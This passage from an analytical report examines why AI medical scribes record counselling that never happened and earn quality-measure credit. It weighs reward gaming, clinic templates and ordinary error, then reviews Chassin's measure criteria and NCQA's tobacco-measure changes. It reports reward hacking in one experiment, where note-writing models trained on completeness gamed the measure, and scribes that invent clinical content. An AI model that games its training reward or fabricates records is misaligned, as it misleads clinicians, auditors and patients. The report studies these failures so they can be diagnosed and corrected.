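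Clinicians' review can also make random errors look deliberate. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 false statements, 5 of which earn credit. Clinicians delete 90% of the statements that earn no credit, but only 30% of the ones that do, because these look harmless. About 13 false statements remain, and 3 or 4 of them earn credit. The share of false statements that earn credit has risen from 5% to 27%, although the model was not biased towards them. Investigators should therefore compare drafts with signed notes before they blame the model for a suspicious pattern.

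### Tests that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about where false entries appear and what makes them go away:

| Test | Model gaming | Institutional choices | Ordinary error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See where false entries cluster | On whatever the training rewarded | On items that earn the institution money or points | Wherever notes usually contain text |
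| Stop paying for an item | No change until the vendor retrains the model | They fall as clinics change their templates and settings | No change |
| Switch to a neutral template | Most remain | Most disappear | Most remain |
| Use the same model where nobody pays for the item | Most remain | Few appear | Most remain |
| Compare the model before and after training | They increase | No difference | No difference |

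Changing the payment, the template or the clinic can show whether the institution is responsible, but not whether the model is gaming the measure or making ordinary errors, because either would appear wherever the model is used. Telling those two apart requires comparing versions of the model from before and after a particular stage of training, which usually only the vendor can do.

The tests are harder to interpret when buyers choose a scribe for its scores. If hospitals chose Scribe Z for its high scores, its false entries would also appear at a clinic with no incentive and under a neutral template. The results would suggest that the model is the source of the problem, although it succeeded because hospitals chose it.

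There is little evidence so far to apply these tests to. In England, records written by doctors changed quickly when payments did, but there appears to be no published equivalent for AI-drafted notes. NCQA plans to retire its measure of nutrition and exercise counselling for children in 2029, which could provide one. If false entries about children's diets then fell while those about tobacco didn't, the institution would be the likely cause. The comparison wouldn't work if a replacement measure rewarded the same sentences.

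The tests by Fox and colleagues and by Ontario's purchasing agency come closest to using a scribe where nobody pays for the item. Both used simulated visits, from which no clinic could earn credit, and the scribes still invented content. Scribes can therefore make false statements even when no clinic is paid for them, though payment could add to the problem. The vendors in Ontario's test did have a reason to do well, since their approval depended on it. No published comparison seems to exist for the neutral template, although a clinic could run one in a few weeks.

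Dandapanthula and colleagues' experiment is the only one here that compares note-writing models before and after training on completeness, and it clearly found gaming. Whether any commercial scribe has had similar training isn't public. On present evidence, ordinary error is the most likely reason an AI draft records counselling that didn't happen. If false credit for one measure rises at one institution while the model stays the same, the institution's templates, settings and review are more likely causes than the model.

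### How the remedy depends on the cause

If the training reward is at fault, the vendor has to change it and retrain the model. The reward should penalise unsupported statements, and reviewers should check notes from the trained model, since the problem may rarely appear before training. A clinic can't do this itself, but it can ask the vendor whether it trains the model on completeness, codes or clinicians' edits, and how it removes edits that the recording doesn't support.

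Retraining the scribe won't help if its template requires "Counselled on alcohol use" for every positive screen, because a better model would follow that instruction more reliably. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems generally, that specifying the right objective becomes more important as systems get better at achieving the one they are given. The remedy is to change the template, who controls it, or what the institution gains from the score. Hospitals should also compare scribes on r and f separately, because Scribe Z beats the others only when the two are combined.

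If the cause is ordinary error, ending the payment would remove a reason to leave false sentences in the note, but the model would keep producing them. Clinics would need better error control, such as a model that writes "not discussed" instead of filling a gap, or software that checks each counselling statement against the transcript. It makes sense for clinics to try a neutral template first, because it costs little and they can do it without the vendor's help. If the false entries disappear, the model won't need retraining.

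## Measures that text alone cannot satisfy

Neutral templates and better error checks make false entries rarer, but a clinic still earns credit for any false sentence that remains. The organisations that write quality measures could instead ask for evidence that a clinical note can't supply by itself.

### Chassin's four criteria

Critics of counselling measures made this argument long before AI scribes existed. In *Accountability Measures* (2010), Chassin, Loeb and colleagues proposed that a measure of a care process should affect payment, accreditation or public reports only if it meets four criteria:

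1. Strong research, meaning more than one study, shows that the process improves patients' health.
2. The measure accurately captures whether clinicians carried out the process.
3. Few other steps have to go right between the process and the better outcome.
4. The measure has little or no chance of causing unintended harm.

They applied these criteria to 28 hospital measures that Medicare shared with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Twenty-two passed. Of the six that failed, three counted smoking counselling and a fourth counted discharge instructions for heart failure patients. All four failed the second criterion because the evidence was a ticked box or a similar entry.

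Chassin and colleagues warned that a hospital could satisfy chart reviewers with a clever discharge form instead of improving care. Other researchers had already found no relationship between hospitals' scores on discharge instructions and their readmission rates. By contrast, reviewers check whether a patient received aspirin after a heart attack by looking at the record of medicines that staff gave.

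The other two failures are also relevant to clinics. Measuring whether patients with heart failure had their heart function tested is too far from the outcome, because the test helps only if the right treatment follows. A deadline for giving antibiotics to patients with pneumonia led hospitals to give antibiotics to people who didn't have pneumonia.

### Alcohol counselling and falls-risk assessment

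Chassin and colleagues thought their criteria might need some adaptation outside hospitals, and they didn't assess alcohol or falls measures. This is how the two would probably do:

| Criterion | Alcohol counselling | Falls-risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of benefit | Passes | Doubtful for the assessment alone |
| Accurate capture | Fails if the note is the only evidence | Fails if the note is the only evidence |
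| Few steps to the outcome | Passes, since the patient only has to act on the advice | Fails, since someone has to treat the risk |
| Little chance of harm | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet* for the alcohol measure cites a meta-analysis of 23 randomised trials and rates the evidence for alcohol counselling as moderate. But the patients in those trials benefited from conversations, and a sentence in the chart does not help a patient who was never counselled.

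The same review shows how a measure can pass a validity test without anyone checking what happened in a visit. Clinicians who scored well on the alcohol measure also tended to score well on depression screening (a correlation of 0.61) and blood pressure screening (0.29). NQF staff rated the measure's validity as moderate on this basis, but clinicians who record everything generously would also score well on all three. The measure's reliability was 0.99 out of 1, which means that chance alone does not explain the differences between clinicians' scores, but differences in their templates could.

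The case for falls-risk assessment is weaker. NCQA dropped a similar measure of whether older patients had a yearly pain assessment. According to Cotiviti's *Summary*, it did so because there was no evidence that asking about pain once a year, without a sign of a problem, leads to better care. Asking about falls likewise prevents them only if it leads to action, such as exercise training or a change of medication. Chassin and colleagues would allow measures of such early steps in clinics, but only alongside measures of what happens next.

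On the fourth criterion, a false "denies falls" can stop the next nurse from asking. A clinic can also raise its alcohol counselling rate by failing to identify drinkers it would have to counsel. The clinic that counselled 21 of 30 unhealthy drinkers had a rate of 70%. If a hurried nurse there had recorded five of the other nine as moderate drinkers, the rate would have been 21 out of 25, or 84%. Using CMS's combined rate wouldn't solve this, because it counts a negative screen as a success and would have risen from 75.5% to 78%.

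This may be a large problem in practice. According to evidence cited in research on the VA's alcohol measure, only 40% of patients who screen positive on a mailed questionnaire also screen positive in the clinic.

### Four kinds of outside evidence

| Evidence | Main cost | How a clinic could game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient's report | A survey with enough replies from patients who needed counselling | Coach patients to remember a brief remark as advice |
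| A health outcome | Long follow-up, and adjustment for differences between patients | Avoid patients who are unlikely to improve |
| A passage in the recording | Storage, consent and reviewers' time | Recite a script for the microphone |
| A second trace, such as a dispensed medicine | Data from pharmacies and other services | Prescribe for or refer patients who don't need it |

The great advantage of a patient's report is that no scribe can write it. Patients forget some advice, but the advice they forget may not have done much good. Patients' reports of smoking counselling predict attempts to quit better than clinicians' records do, according to the VA researchers. A survey can also ask patients directly about drinking, which would expose a clinic that avoids finding drinkers. However, clinicians may become blunter so that patients remember the advice, when a gentler conversation might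 work better.

Small samples are a more serious problem. Suppose 400 members of a health plan return a survey and 12.5% of them smoke, which was the national rate in 2020. Only those 50 smokers can say whether a doctor advised them to quit. If 35 say yes, the plan's rate is 70%, give or take 13 points. If half the patients replied at the clinic with 30 unhealthy drinkers, each answer would move the rate by almost 7 points. Surveys can therefore work for large plans, but they barely work for single clinics.

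Outcome measures directly track whether patients drink less, stop smoking or avoid falls, but they need even larger samples. NCQA's *Proposed New Measure for HEDIS MY 2026* (2025) cites a study in which 55% of adult smokers had tried to quit in the past year but only about 8% had succeeded for six months or more. If good counselling raised that success rate from 8% to 10%, researchers would need more than 3,000 smokers at each of two clinics to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Liver disease and lung cancer take years or decades to appear, by which time many patients will have changed doctors or insurers.

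The outcome may also come from the chart, and an AI scribe can get that wrong too, for example when a patient tells the doctor that he has cut down to two beers a week. A laboratory test would be harder to fake, but it costs money and patients can refuse it. One of the three goal-based measures that NCQA proposed for 2027 counts patients who achieve their goals. Achieving a goal is closer to a real benefit than discussing it, but clinicians could steer patients towards easy goals.

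A measure could also require each counselling statement to link to the passage in the recording that supports it. An auditor checking 21 credited patients could then listen to five minutes of each visit in under two hours, instead of spending seven hours on complete 20-minute visits. The links would only help the auditor find false credit, since counselling that the note left out would have no link. The software could also link to the wrong passage, such as a question about advice from a previous doctor. Clinics would have to keep recordings much longer than many do now, and they would need another form of proof for patients who refuse recording.

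A second trace is often the cheapest of the four, because pharmacies and specialists already send claims to insurers. In *Lung Association Comments on Proposed HEDIS Measure Changes for Measure Year 2026* (2025), the American Lung Association argued that NCQA's tobacco proposal should apply a similar standard to counselling. The measure counts medicines dispensed rather than just prescribed, so the association said that plans should also have to confirm that counselling took place, and that a referral to a telephone quitline or a leaflet shouldn't be enough.

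Much useful counselling leaves no evidence outside the note. NCQA cites national figures from 2005 to 2008 showing that 20.9% of tobacco users at doctors' offices received counselling and 7.6% received medication. A measure that counted only medication would have credited little more than a third as many patients as one that counted counselling. It would also have penalised doctors whose patients couldn't afford the medicine or bought nicotine gum without a prescription. If clinics earned credit for prescriptions, some might also prescribe too readily, as hospitals did with antibiotics for pneumonia.

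No single alternative to note text suits every measure. For falls, a completed referral or a started treatment would work well, because the assessment has little value unless one follows. Brief alcohol counselling often involves nothing beyond the conversation, so recordings or patient surveys would be better evidence.

### The tobacco measure moves to electronic records

While critics were asking for evidence from outside the chart, NCQA was moving its tobacco counselling measure from a survey of health plan members to electronic clinical data. The survey asked smokers whether a clinician had advised them to quit and had discussed medication or other ways of quitting. In *Retiring and Replacing HEDIS Measures, 2024-2026* (2023), Reynolds announced that NCQA planned to retire the survey measure once its replacement was ready.

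NCQA published the replacement for comment in February 2025 and decided to adopt it for 2026 (*HEDIS Measurement Year 2026 Post-Public Comment Summary Report*, 2025). In August 2025, NCQA confirmed that the survey measure was retired (*HEDIS MY 2026*, 2025).

NCQA gave several reasons for the change. The survey covered only adults who currently used tobacco, so it couldn't measure how many patients clinicians had screened, and it left out adolescents. NCQA had also removed the survey measure from its 2024 ratings of Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, because of insufficient data. The new measure covers a plan's whole eligible population, which removes the small-sample problem. But a larger sample reduces only chance variation, not errors from false entries.

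NCQA also argued that the new measure would be more accurate. In *Tobacco Cessation HEDIS Measure Planned for MY 2026* (2025), Kolinski quotes Jules Reich, an NCQA analyst, who said that replacing self-reported data with electronic data "enables more accurate results". Supporting that claim would require a comparison with actual visits, which Kolinski's article doesn't offer. Reich also said that clinicians can often bill for screening and counselling, and that this encourages them to document both accurately. Payment does encourage clinicians to document counselling, but it does so whether or not the entry is accurate, as England's payments for smoking advice suggest.

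The new measure has another weakness for patients aged 12 to 17, for whom only counselling counts as help. NCQA's proposal cites the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care, which found too little evidence to judge whether primary care can help adolescents quit. The American Academy of Pediatrics still recommends counselling them, which may well be sensible, but this part of the measure would probably not meet Chassin's first criterion.

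Most commenters supported the change. NCQA lists objections about missing codes, the work of implementing them, which tobacco products counted and which patients to exclude. It responded by adding codes, clarifying that the measure covers any commercial tobacco product, and excluding patients in palliative care. NCQA doesn't include the loss of patients' reports among the main themes in its summary. In 2019, the American Lung Association opposed dropping the survey measure for Medicare plans. By 2025 it supported the new measure but asked for proof that counselling had occurred.

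Government programmes are following NCQA. CMS's *Final 2026 Call Letter for the Quality Rating System (QRS)* (2026) removes the survey measure from the ratings of Affordable Care Act exchange plans, starting with the 2027 ratings. CMS will collect the new measure that year but won't score it before 2028. Several commenters worried that plans lacked the systems to report structured clinical data, but everyone who commented on the survey measure's removal supported it. CMS has also proposed deleting the four tobacco questions from its survey of exchange members.

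CMS retired the survey measure from Medicaid's 2027 set for adults, so health plans will supply no tobacco data that year. Link (2026) complained about this gap on behalf of the American Lung Association in *Comments of Jacqueline Link*. In February 2026 an advisory group voted to recommend the new measure for 2028, according to Mathematica, the research firm that runs the review. CMS expected to announce its decision by the end of 2026.

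The measure now relies on the medical record instead of the patient's recall. A smoker's survey answer doesn't depend on how fully or loosely the doctor's notes record counselling, but the new rate depends on the recording rate, r, and the false-credit rate, f, and AI scribes can change both. Keeping the old questions for a few years, even in a small national sample, would have let researchers see whether patients noticed any rise in recorded counselling, as postal surveys did in England. Other national health surveys may still show a large gap between recorded counselling and what patients report, but they won't identify which plans are responsible.

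### The case for documentation measures

Documentation measures have real advantages. They are cheap, because clinics need the record anyway and a program can count coded entries for every patient.

Quality measures can also lead clinicians to do more. NCQA cites a federal guideline that found strong evidence that reminders, such as chart stickers or computer prompts, increase how often clinicians help smokers. According to the same guideline, even advice lasting less than three minutes helps some people quit. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *TSC-E Tobacco Use Screening and Cessation Intervention* recommends using prompts in the electronic record to meet the new measure. The measure works if a clinic adds a prompt to earn credit and a doctor then talks about quitting with a smoker who would otherwise have received no advice.

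Alcohol screening results are less encouraging. Among clinicians who reported the measure to Medicare, the average rate was 74.5% in 2012 and 74.0% in 2015. Different clinicians may have reported in different years, so some could have improved without raising the average. In hospitals, the share of heart attack patients prescribed a beta-blocker at discharge rose from 87.3% in 2002 to 98.3% in 2009. Chassin and colleagues regard that as real progress. However, they had no comparison group, and a prescription is easier to verify than a conversation.

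A written record is also useful in itself. A doctor who sees that a colleague discussed alcohol in March can ask in October how the plan is going. Clinicians also deserve credit for work they used to leave out of the chart, and recording that work seems to explain much of the rise in documented counselling at the VA. Most measures based on patients' reports or pharmacy data would not improve the written record.

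These are good reasons to keep documenting counselling, but weaker reasons to pay for the documentation. Chassin and colleagues would let hospitals continue to use, for internal improvement, measures that fail their criteria, but not for accreditation, public reports or payment. A clinic could also keep its alcohol prompt and counselling notes if Medicare stopped scoring them, although some clinics would probably drop both without the payment.
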